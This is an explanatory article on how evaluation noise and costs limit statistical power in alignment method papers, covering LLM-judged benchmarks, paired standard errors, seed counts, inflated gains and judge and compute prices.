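# How evaluation costs limit statistical power in alignment method papers

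## What alignment method papers compare and how they measure it

Aligning a language model means training it to behave as people want, for instance to follow instructions helpfully without causing harm. Much of the published work consists of method papers, in which researchers propose a training technique and claim that it aligns a model better than existing ones. To support the claim, they train a model with the new technique and compare its answers with those of a baseline, which is either a model trained with an existing method or an untreated model.

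Open-ended requests have no single correct answer that a program could check. Having people compare answers is slow and costs money, so most papers use another language model as a judge, often through a paid API. The judge scores answers or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks that model's answer over a reference answer.

### One study from start to finish

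Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a new training objective and tested it in four settings. One setting began with Llama-3-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Because a base model has learned only to continue text, they first trained it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This took one pass through UltraChat-200k, a public collection of conversations.

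Preference optimization came next. This step trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. The pairs came from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored the candidate answers. The standard form of preference optimization is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each answer, DPO takes the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to it, and subtracts the same quantity for a frozen copy of the SFT model. Call the result the answer's shift. Training then pushes down this loss:

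−log σ(β × (shift of the better answer − shift of the worse answer))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a chosen constant. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the SFT model. SimPO drops the frozen copy. It replaces the shift with the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) and subtracts a fixed margin, so a narrow lead for the better answer still leaves a sizeable loss.

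Meng and colleagues trained one model with SimPO, one with DPO and seven with other published methods, all from the same SFT model. They tuned each method, trying four learning rates for every method and three values of β for DPO. Each final model then answered three fixed sets of prompts, and GPT-4 models judged the answers. The main table lists every method's scores, with the best in bold. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the three sets, the judge rated the DPO model's answer above the reference answer 15.5% of the time and the SimPO model's 20.3% of the time.

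Finally, Meng and colleagues ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see whether that part matters. One removed the averaging over tokens, and the other set the margin to zero. Both were run in the two settings that used the smaller Mistral-7B instead of Llama. Setting the margin to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 6.5 points in one setting and 0.6 in the other. Whether the 0.6-point drop is meaningful depends on how much the score varies by chance.

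Later authors have kept this plan and changed the details. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared their own objective with DPO and SimPO. The largest of their four starting points was the 8-billion-parameter SFT model of Meng and colleagues. They used the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with two newer judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaged the results. Their reference answers came from the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement over SFT. In the SimPO table, 50% would mean parity with GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model, so readers cannot compare win rates across the two papers. Najafi and Fyshe ran all four of their ablations on a 360-million-parameter model.

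### Three recurring test sets

| Test set | Prompts | Reference answers | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 takes its 805 prompts from five older instruction sets. According to the maintainers' *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the judge sees both answers in random order and replies with a single token. The software reads the probability the judge gave each choice, so a verdict can be a fraction such as 0.7 as well as a plain win or loss. The raw win rate is the average of these verdicts.

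Judges favor long answers, and model builders can exploit that. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, to answer with as much detail as possible, and its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they prompted it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the reference, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions. This length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate under the same two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Most method papers that use AlpacaEval 2 now lead with the length-controlled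 win rate, which is an estimate from a fitted model rather than a simple average of verdicts.

Arena-Hard comes from the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the group sorted 200,000 questions from the site into more than 4,000 topics, had a language model rate the questions on seven criteria such as specificity and complexity, kept 250 high-scoring topics and drew two prompts from each. Most of the prompts pose technical problems. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model acting as judge first writes its own solution and then states its preference on a five-point scale, so that a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers twice,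 swapping their positions, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired contests, converts these judgments into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. It has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a second turn that builds on the first. The judge grades each answer without comparing it to another model's. The grades fall close together. In one of the four settings Meng and colleagues tested, the SFT model and all nine methods scored between 6.7 and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Meng and colleagues concede that randomness may explain such small differences.

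The original judges are now several generations old. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* says that the official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and that the toolkit has since added a GPT-4.1 option, whose scores are not comparable with the published ones. Arena-Hard's second version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as its judges. Both benchmarks still use a language model to judge answers to a fixed list of prompts.

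### Where chance enters

Repeating all the work behind a table like the one in *SimPO* with the same recipe would produce different scores, for four reasons.

The prompts are a sample. Another 805 instructions of the same kind would include more that suit one model and fewer that suit another.

Decoding, the step in which a finished model writes its answers, usually involves drawing each next word at random from the likely ones. A higher temperature setting makes the less likely words more likely to be drawn. Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 for the Llama models on AlpacaEval 2, so the answers depend a good deal on the decoding seed, the number that fixes the random draws. On Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, removing nearly all of the randomness.

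The judge's scores can also vary between runs. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same Arena-Hard answers from one model three times at temperature zero, and the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. The spread is small, but it comes from a single model and covers only the judge's inconsistency on identical answers.

Finally, results also depend on the training seed. It fixes choices such as the order of the preference pairs, so the same recipe gives a different model with each new seed. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compares loss functions written by GPT-4 with baselines that include DPO. It reports results for two DPO models made with the same recipe, one trained for the paper and one released by Hugging Face. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the reference, the paper's own model had a length-controlled win rate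 of 12.81% and the public one 14.73%. With the SFT model as the reference, the paper's own model scored higher, at 63.34% against 59.88%. These gaps do not isolate the effect of the training seed, because the two runs may also have differed in software or hardware, and decoding adds noise of its own. But the table lists both models under the same method, and many authors would report gaps of that size as progress.

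### Standard errors, intervals and power

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. It usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate.

Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B were neighbours on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, which is also reproduced on PyPI. Guanaco-65B had a win rate of 71.8% and Vicuna-13B 70.4%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points. Their 95% confidence intervals, 68.7% to 74.9% and 67.3% to 73.5%, mostly overlap. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the 1.4-point difference would be about 2.3 points.

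Guanaco and Vicuna answered the same 805 prompts, so their results are not independent. A paired comparison analyses the difference prompt by prompt, which removes the noise that both models share. Suppose, with invented counts, that the judge reached the same verdict on both models for 644 prompts, and that of the remaining 161, Guanaco alone won 86 and Vicuna alone won 75. The difference is 11 prompts, or 1.4 points, and pairing lowers its standard error to about 1.6 points. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 4.5 points, which includes zero, so this test could not establish which model is better.

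Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. If Guanaco's true lead were 1.4 points, a test like this one would detect it about one time in seven. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the true lead would have to be roughly 4.5 points, which is called the test's minimum detectable gain.

The standard errors in this example are calculated from the spread of verdicts across prompts. This spread already includes most of the noise from decoding and from the judge, since an unlucky answer or an odd verdict on one prompt makes the verdicts scatter more. It does not include variation from the training seed. A lucky seed can improve the answers to many prompts at once, and detecting this requires another training run, because any additional prompts would go to the same trained model.

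LMSYS compared the three test sets by the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading chatbots, ranging from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4 Turbo, the share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. These shares are likely to be lower in a method paper, because two models trained from the same SFT model that differ only in the loss function will often score much closer together.

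### What a fixed budget has to cover

All of these remedies cost money. A new prompt requires an answer from every model and a verdict on each answer. A repeated judgment requires another call to the judge. Each new training seed or ablation requires a full training run and a full evaluation of the resulting model. The main table in *SimPO* covers 40 models, and under the test sets' standard procedures each needs about 2,100 judgments, or about 85,000 in all. Two more seeds for each of the 36 preference-optimized models would have added 72 training runs and about 150,000 judgments. Even LMSYS, which built Arena-Hard, judged each model on its leaderboard only once, "due to limited budget". Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more prompts, judgments, seeds and ablations, and their choice determines how small a gain they can distinguish from noise.

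## How many prompts, judgments and training runs a gain requires

A gain is the difference between two measured scores, and the noise in both scores ends up in it. Noise is easiest to add up as variance, the square of the standard error, because the variances of independent sources simply sum. When a new method and a baseline answer the same prompts, the variance of the measured gain is roughly

P/n + 2D/(n·a·s) + 2V/(n·a·s·r·j) + B/j + 2T/s

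The small letters are things researchers can buy: n prompts, a answers per prompt, s training runs per method, and r verdicts on each answer from each of j judges. The capitals are sources of noise, each a variance:

- P: how much the true gain differs from prompt to prompt. A method may help with coding questions and hurt with poems.
- D: how much a model's score on one prompt changes when it writes a new answer.
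- V: how much a judge's verdict on the same answer changes when the judge runs again.
- B: how much the gain changes from one judge to another because judges have different tastes.
- T: how much a model's overall score changes when researchers retrain it with a new seed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the prompt and decoding parts of the formula. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's score in a similar way and includes judges. The training-run part follows the same logic. The formula ignores interactions, such as a random seed that raises scores only on some prompts.

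| Purchase | Prompts (P) | Decoding (D) | Judge's inconsistency (V) | Judge's taste (B) | Training run (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | smaller | smaller | smaller | same | same |
| More answers per prompt | same | smaller | smaller | same | same |
| Repeated verdicts | same | same | smaller | same | same |
| More judges | same | same | smaller | smaller | same |
| More training runs | same | smaller | smaller | same | smaller |

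The two columns on the right matter most for method papers, because a bigger test set does nothing for either.

A judge distorts a comparison when it favors one model's style, but does little harm when it is equally strict with every model, since both scores fall. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench and judge one another. Four of the five judges rated Gemini 3 Flash above GPT-5.2, by 0.11 to 0.19 points on the ten-point scale, but GPT-5.2 rated itself 0.47 points above Gemini. Adding prompts would only make the estimate of each judge's preference more precise. Rerunning the same judge also helps little. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge.

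Adding judges averages out the biases they don't share. If they all favor long answers, the average score will be biased towards long answers too, and repeating the judgments won't reveal this. Correcting a shared bias requires an outside standard, such as a sample of human labels.

The size of the B part depends on the scoring format. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges rated answers from 0 to 5. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the test set, to be distinguishable from noise. The nine included a deliberately weak judge, which raises these figures. When the judges instead picked the better of two answers, their disagreement over systems almost disappeared, which should help AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, since both compare pairs. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its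 answer came first than when it came second. Arena-Hard judges both orders, which cancels this bias, while AlpacaEval 2 picks the order at random, which turns the bias into extra noise.

### Standard errors for a score and for a gain

Miller treats the prompts in a test set as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score on prompt i is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average the model would get on that prompt over endless answers, and εᵢ is the luck of this particular answer. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the average over n prompts is the variance of one score divided by n, so

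SE = √(Var(s)/n)

For verdicts that are plain wins or losses, Var(s) equals p(1 − p), where p is the win rate.

Now take two models, A and B. If only their two standard errors are known, the best an outside reader can do is an unpaired comparison:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

A paired comparison applies the first formula to the differences on each prompt, and writing out their variance gives

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B)

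where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If the models tend to succeed on the same prompts, ρ is positive and the standard error falls. Pairing costs nothing beyond saving the verdicts, but nobody can do it afterwards from a table of averages.

These formulas hold for averages of prompt scores. The length-controlled win rate comes from a fitted regression, so it needs a different method, usually the bootstrap. This involves resampling the prompts with replacement and refitting the regression many times, then measuring the spread of the results.

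The number of prompts follows in two steps. Call a gain statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which happens when the measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain is Δ, measured gains scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above Δ − 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power that point has to coincide with the threshold, so Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, or 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the standard error of a paired comparison and solving for n gives Miller's sample-size formula:

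n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (P + 2D/a) / Δ²

Here D also includes the judge's inconsistency, and both models have the same D. Because Δ is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of prompts needed.

In an example, Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, no decoding noise, a correlation of 0.5 and a gain of 3 points. Miller calculates that this requires 969 prompts and recommends that new test sets have at least 1,000. However, Miller mistakenly sets P to 1/9. The paired formula gives 1/12 for a correlation of 0.5, so about 730 prompts would be enough. The recommendation is still reasonable, since real verdicts are noisier than the scores in this example.

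### A worked example with 805 prompts

Suppose two models each have a standard error of 1.45 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. That is what a win rate of about 22% produces when every verdict is a plain win or loss. Unpaired, the standard error of the gain is 1.45 × √2 = 2.05 points, and the minimum detectable gain is 2.80 × 2.05 = 5.7 points. Pairing multiplies both by √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the gain (points) | Minimum detectable gain (points) |
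|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 2.05 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.8 |

SimPO's measured lead over DPO in the Llama setting described earlier was 4.8 points. If the true gain were that large, the unpaired test would detect it 65% of the time, and a paired test at a correlation of 0.5 would detect it 91% of the time. For a true gain of 2 points, the paired test would need about 3,300 prompts, four times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has. These figures don't account for variation between training runs or bias in the judge's ratings.

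The best evidence on which row of the table applies to real models comes from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question, mostly on coding, mathematics and other tests with checkable answers. On most of these tests, the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and so to a minimum detectable gain of 4.1 points in the example. Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which half the variance of a score comes from how hard the questions are and half from chance variation in the answers. Two similar language models share the variance from difficulty, so pairing removes it.

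### New answers or new prompts

The noise left after pairing consists of P, which Wang calls data noise, and D, which Wang calls prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Method papers compare models trained from the same checkpoint. For one such pair, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, data noise was only about one sixth of prediction noise.

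When prediction noise dominates, having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores adds a lot of statistical power. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For typical models that solve about half of them, a measured difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired comparison of averaged scores.

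Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise from sampling answers, although it seems to take less compute than averaging repeated answers. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of a score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from chance in the answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question is a certain success or a certain failure. The variance from the questions rises to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang likewise found similar total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, another coding test, though the make-up of the noise differed. The greedy decoding that Meng and colleagues used on Arena-Hard may therefore have made their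 scores repeatable without making them more precise.

An exception was multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. On these, the paired noise was closer to that of two independent models. More seriously, Wang's data contain no judged tests of open-ended answers, so the split between P and D for AlpacaEval 2 is still a guess.

For a fixed number of verdicts, adding new prompts is never worse than collecting new answers to old prompts, because new prompts shrink P as well as D. Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense when the test set is fixed or when good prompts are expensive to write.

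### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds to the variance a term for every pair of prompts in the same group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sₖ − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ k in the same group

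where s̄ is the average score. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products average out to about zero. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points against 0.44 for the simple one. For a gain, the same formula applies to the paired differences.

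A shorter formula for planning multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of prompts per group and c is the correlation between scores in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this kind of formula on grade-school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates and 9.2 points, about 3.5 times as large, with ten problems from each of ten templates. The short formula predicted that it would be 2.8 times as large, and a version that also allowed for drawing from a small pool of templates came within a few percent.

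Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from 250 topics, with two prompts per topic. If the gains on two prompts from the same topic had a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error would be about 10% larger than the simple formula gives, because that formula treats prompts as independent. An error of that size is tolerable, but a homemade test set with many variations of a handful of scenarios could be far less precise than its prompt count suggests.

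### Small test sets

All the intervals above also rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated test results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often for smaller sets. The normal interval can also extend above 100%, and it has zero width when a model gets every question right. The bootstrap performed poorly as well.

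Their replacements depend on the design:

- For one model, they recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that pulls the estimate slightly toward 50% and never leaves the possible range. Equally good is a Bayesian interval, the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution.
- For two models tested separately, they draw random values from each model's Beta distribution and subtract.
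- For paired comparisons, they fit a model in which the two systems' results on each question are correlated. They draw many candidate accuracies and correlations, and weight each by how well it fits the data.
- For grouped questions, they do the same with a separate accuracy for each group.

The simulations slightly favor the Bayesian intervals because the true accuracies were drawn from the uniform distribution that these intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The choice of interval matters little for AlpacaEval 2, where the normal and Wilson intervals differ by little more than a tenth of a percentage point at 805 prompts and a 22% win rate. It matters more for MT-Bench's 80 questions and for the small custom sets that papers use to test for a specific behavior.

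*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well 19 models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The Wilson interval is nearly the same.

How one counts the trials matters much more. Baig and colleagues asked each model about every pair four times, using both orders, each with and without the research question behind the proposals. They then averaged the four probabilities into one verdict per pair, with half credit for an exact tie, which correctly leaves 92 trials. Treating all 368 queries as separate trials would have narrowed the interval to 55% to 65% without adding any evidence about other proposals.

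The 92 labels provide less information than 92 independent ones would, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, and one researcher supplied 38 of the labels. If this overlap raised the variance by half, the interval would run from about 48% to 72%. Baig and colleagues warn that the limited number of pairs makes it hard to rank the models.

### Seeds needed per method

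None of these standard errors includes the variation between training runs, which can be estimated only by repeating the training. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) notes that its first round of experiments could not estimate this variation because each configuration was trained only once.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score across training runs on a fixed set of prompts. The average of s runs has variance σ²/s, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/s. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors again and solving for s gives the number of seeds per method:

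s = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

| Seed standard deviation σ | Gain of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 44 | 16 |

The last row is plausible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning, uses a seed standard deviation of about 5 points and concludes that proving a 2-point gain would take about a hundred seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model. Both figures are for accuracy. Later sections cover how much preference-optimized models vary.

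The small numbers in the table are too low because the calculation treats σ as known. Estimating σ from the same few runs calls for a t-test, which raises the entry of 4 to about 6. The entries of 1 are usable only if earlier experiments have established σ.

σ is itself hard to estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, bases its seed counts on six runs and describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. A simple calculation supports this. With six runs from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The seed count depends on σ², so if the computed requirement is 16 seeds, the true requirement could be anywhere from 6 to 96.

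Pairing can help here too. If both methods use the same seeds, and so see the preference pairs in the same order, their scores may rise and fall together. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the per-seed difference between methods. This estimate replaces σ√2 in the formula. Pairing saves fewer runs if the two methods respond differently to the same seed, as they may when their loss functions differ.

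We can compare the effects of adding prompts, judgments and training runs using the paired example with a standard error of 1.45 points. We assume that decoding and the judge's inconsistency account for four fifths of the variance in that example (roughly the upper limit for data noise on MATH500), and that the training run adds a standard deviation of 1 point to each model's score.

| Design | Verdicts per method | Training runs per method | Standard error of the gain | Minimum detectable gain |
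|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 prompts, one answer each | 805 | 1 | 2.03 | 5.7 |
| 805 prompts, four answers each | 3,220 | 1 | 1.69 | 4.7 |
| 3,220 prompts, one answer each | 3,220 | 1 | 1.59 | 4.4 |
| 805 prompts, one answer each from four runs | 3,220 | 4 | 1.16 | 3.2 |

A seed standard deviation of just 1 point cancels the benefit of pairing and returns the minimum detectable gain to 5.7 points. The three larger designs use the same number of verdicts, and the one with four training runs per method is clearly the most sensitive, though it requires six more training runs across the two methods. If the seed standard deviation were below about half a point, adding prompts would be the better choice. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point and one run per method, the minimum detectable gain cannot fall below 4.0 points however many prompts are used, because the standard error cannot fall below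 √2 points.

### Inflated gains

Low power causes missed discoveries and also distorts the gains that do reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes this distortion for noisy studies in general. It proposes that researchers calculate both the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign and the average factor by which it overstates the true effect.

If the true gain is 2 points and the unpaired standard error is 2.05, the power is 16%. A measured gain must exceed 4.0 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true gain. Significant results average 5.1 points, two and a half times the true gain, and about 1% of them have the wrong sign. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 raises the power to 28% and lowers the average significant result to 3.7 points. At 80% power, significant results overstate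 the true gain by only about an eighth on average.

A reader who sees only the significant results of many such experiments will therefore think the methods work much better than they do. Card and colleagues warned in 2020 that language-processing experiments often have too little power for the effects they claim.

Picking the best of several attempts inflates results in a similar way, even without a significance test. *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors* quotes Ron Kohavi, who applies the term "winner's curse" to both kinds of inflation. If a team tries four learning rates, three values of β and two batch sizes, and all 24 configurations are equally good, their scores differ only by noise. The highest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.45 points, the winner's score is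 therefore too high by about 2.8 points on average.

In practice the 24 models answer the same prompts, which makes the inflation smaller. If the set happens to contain many prompts that suit this kind of model, all 24 scores rise together and no configuration gains an advantage. Only noise that the configurations do not share can change which one scores highest. A correlation of ρ therefore multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ), which brings it to 2.0 points when ρ is 0.5. Training-run noise raises it again, because each configuration is a separate run. If this noise is independent across runs and has a standard deviation of 1 point, the inflation is back at 2.8 points. Real differences between configurations reduce the inflation, because a truly better configuration then tends to score highest.

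How much of this inflation ends up in the reported gain depends on how the authors tune the baseline. If they also choose the baseline as the best of 24 equally noisy configurations, the two inflations cancel on average. If they try 24 configurations of the new method but only four of the baseline, the gain is still inflated by about 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.5, before counting training-run noise. If they try only one baseline configuration, the gain is inflated by the full 2.0 points. An ordinary confidence interval around the winner does not account for this inflation. To remove it, the authors can retrain the chosen configuration with a new seed and score it on prompts that played no part in the choice.

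Comparing many finished models raises the same issue. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for statistical tests, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

TASTE is another case, since Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, each score would have had a standard error of 5.2 points, and the top score would have averaged just under 60%. The reported scores have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the spread that chance would produce among equally good models. Fable 5 may well be better than the others, but its first place is weak evidence of that.

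## What evaluation costs, from published budgets and prices

Researchers writing a method paper pay to train the models, generate the models' answers to the test prompts, and have a judge score those answers. We can estimate each cost separately from published prices, and then check whether researchers who trained each model once could have afforded to train it three times.

### Judge fees

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are designed to be cheap. One AlpacaEval run costs less than $10 in OpenAI credits and takes under three minutes, according to the project's PyPI page. In April 2024, LMSYS put the cost of a run at $25 for Arena-Hard and $10 for MT-Bench, and Li and colleagues later gave $20 for Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard costs more mainly because its judge's replies are much longer. Human judgments cost far more. The AlpacaEval maintainers paid crowdworkers $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or about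 $240 for 805.

The prices for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are based on GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, at $10 per million input tokens. At that rate, $10 buys about 1,240 input tokens per AlpacaEval judgment. The table below prices the same workload at the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* and in a later OpenAI price list, both from September 2026.

| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One AlpacaEval 2 run | One Arena-Hard run |
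|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | up to $10 | $20–25 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | up to $2 | $4–7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | up to $0.10 | $0.20–0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | up to $10 | $20–42 |

A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more than the table shows because it writes more tokens. Authors who can wait for their results can send requests in bulk, which OpenAI discounts by 50% for most models.

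The most capable judge in the table costs at least as much per run as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, while the cheapest is nearly free. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), the same pattern holds across AI models, where the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but measuring the newest capabilities remains expensive.

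Paying more for a judge does not reliably get better verdicts. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of ten judge setups, which cost from $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 judgments. The cheapest judge, the open model Gemma 4 31B, tied for the highest agreement with the human votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The most expensive judge scored 0.15, a difference well within the margin of error. These values are low, but the researchers reached only 0.2 when they relabeled 200 prompts themselves.

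At such prices, authors could also afford many more prompts. In the earlier paired example, detecting a true gain of 2 points took about 3,300 prompts, before counting variation between training runs. Judging that many in AlpacaEval's format would cost about $41 per model with GPT-4 Turbo and $8 with GPT-4.1. Finding the prompts can also be cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4 Turbo rate the 200,000 user questions from which they built Arena-Hard cost about $500, and that an open Llama model could have done it for about $45. Questions written by experts are much more expensive. The 500 in GPQA, a science test, cost more than $120,000.

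Evaluation also costs more when a provider retires a judge model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, a judge for the second version of Arena-Hard, on January 14, 2027. Once a judge is retired, authors can't add a new model to an old table without paying to rescore every baseline with another judge. This is affordable at $10 to $25 per model, if someone has kept the baselines' answers or the trained models.

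### The price of three seeds in one paper

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out a budget. The method varies β, which DPO holds constant, during training so that the loss keeps responding to the preference pairs. The paper follows the training setup of Meng and colleagues, starting from Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Its main table compares 11 trained methods and the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with one score for each combination of method, model and metric.

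An LSC-DPO training run takes at most two hours on four H200 GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours. If the other methods are equally fast, training the 22 models in the table took at most 176 GPU-hours, and training each with three seeds would take at most 528. These totals are probably slight overestimates, because methods such as SimPO don't use a frozen reference model and so require less computation.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about long videos, prices an H200 at $4 per GPU-hour. At that rate, one seed costs $704 and three cost $2,112.

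Generating the answers adds very little to the cost. The two test sets require 965 answers from each model. LMSYS recorded an average of 585 tokens per answer for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard. At 600 tokens per answer, a GPU that generates 2,000 tokens per second by processing many prompts at once would finish in about five minutes. Even with ten more minutes to load the model, the cost would be $1.

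Judge fees cost up to $20 per model, or $10 for each test set, according to the benchmarks' own figures. The SFT model needs to be scored only once, no matter how many seeds are run afterward.

| Item | One seed | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 22 | 66 |
| Training compute at $4 per GPU-hour | $704 | $2,112 |
| Models to score, including SFT | 24 | 68 |
| Answer generation | $24 | $68 |
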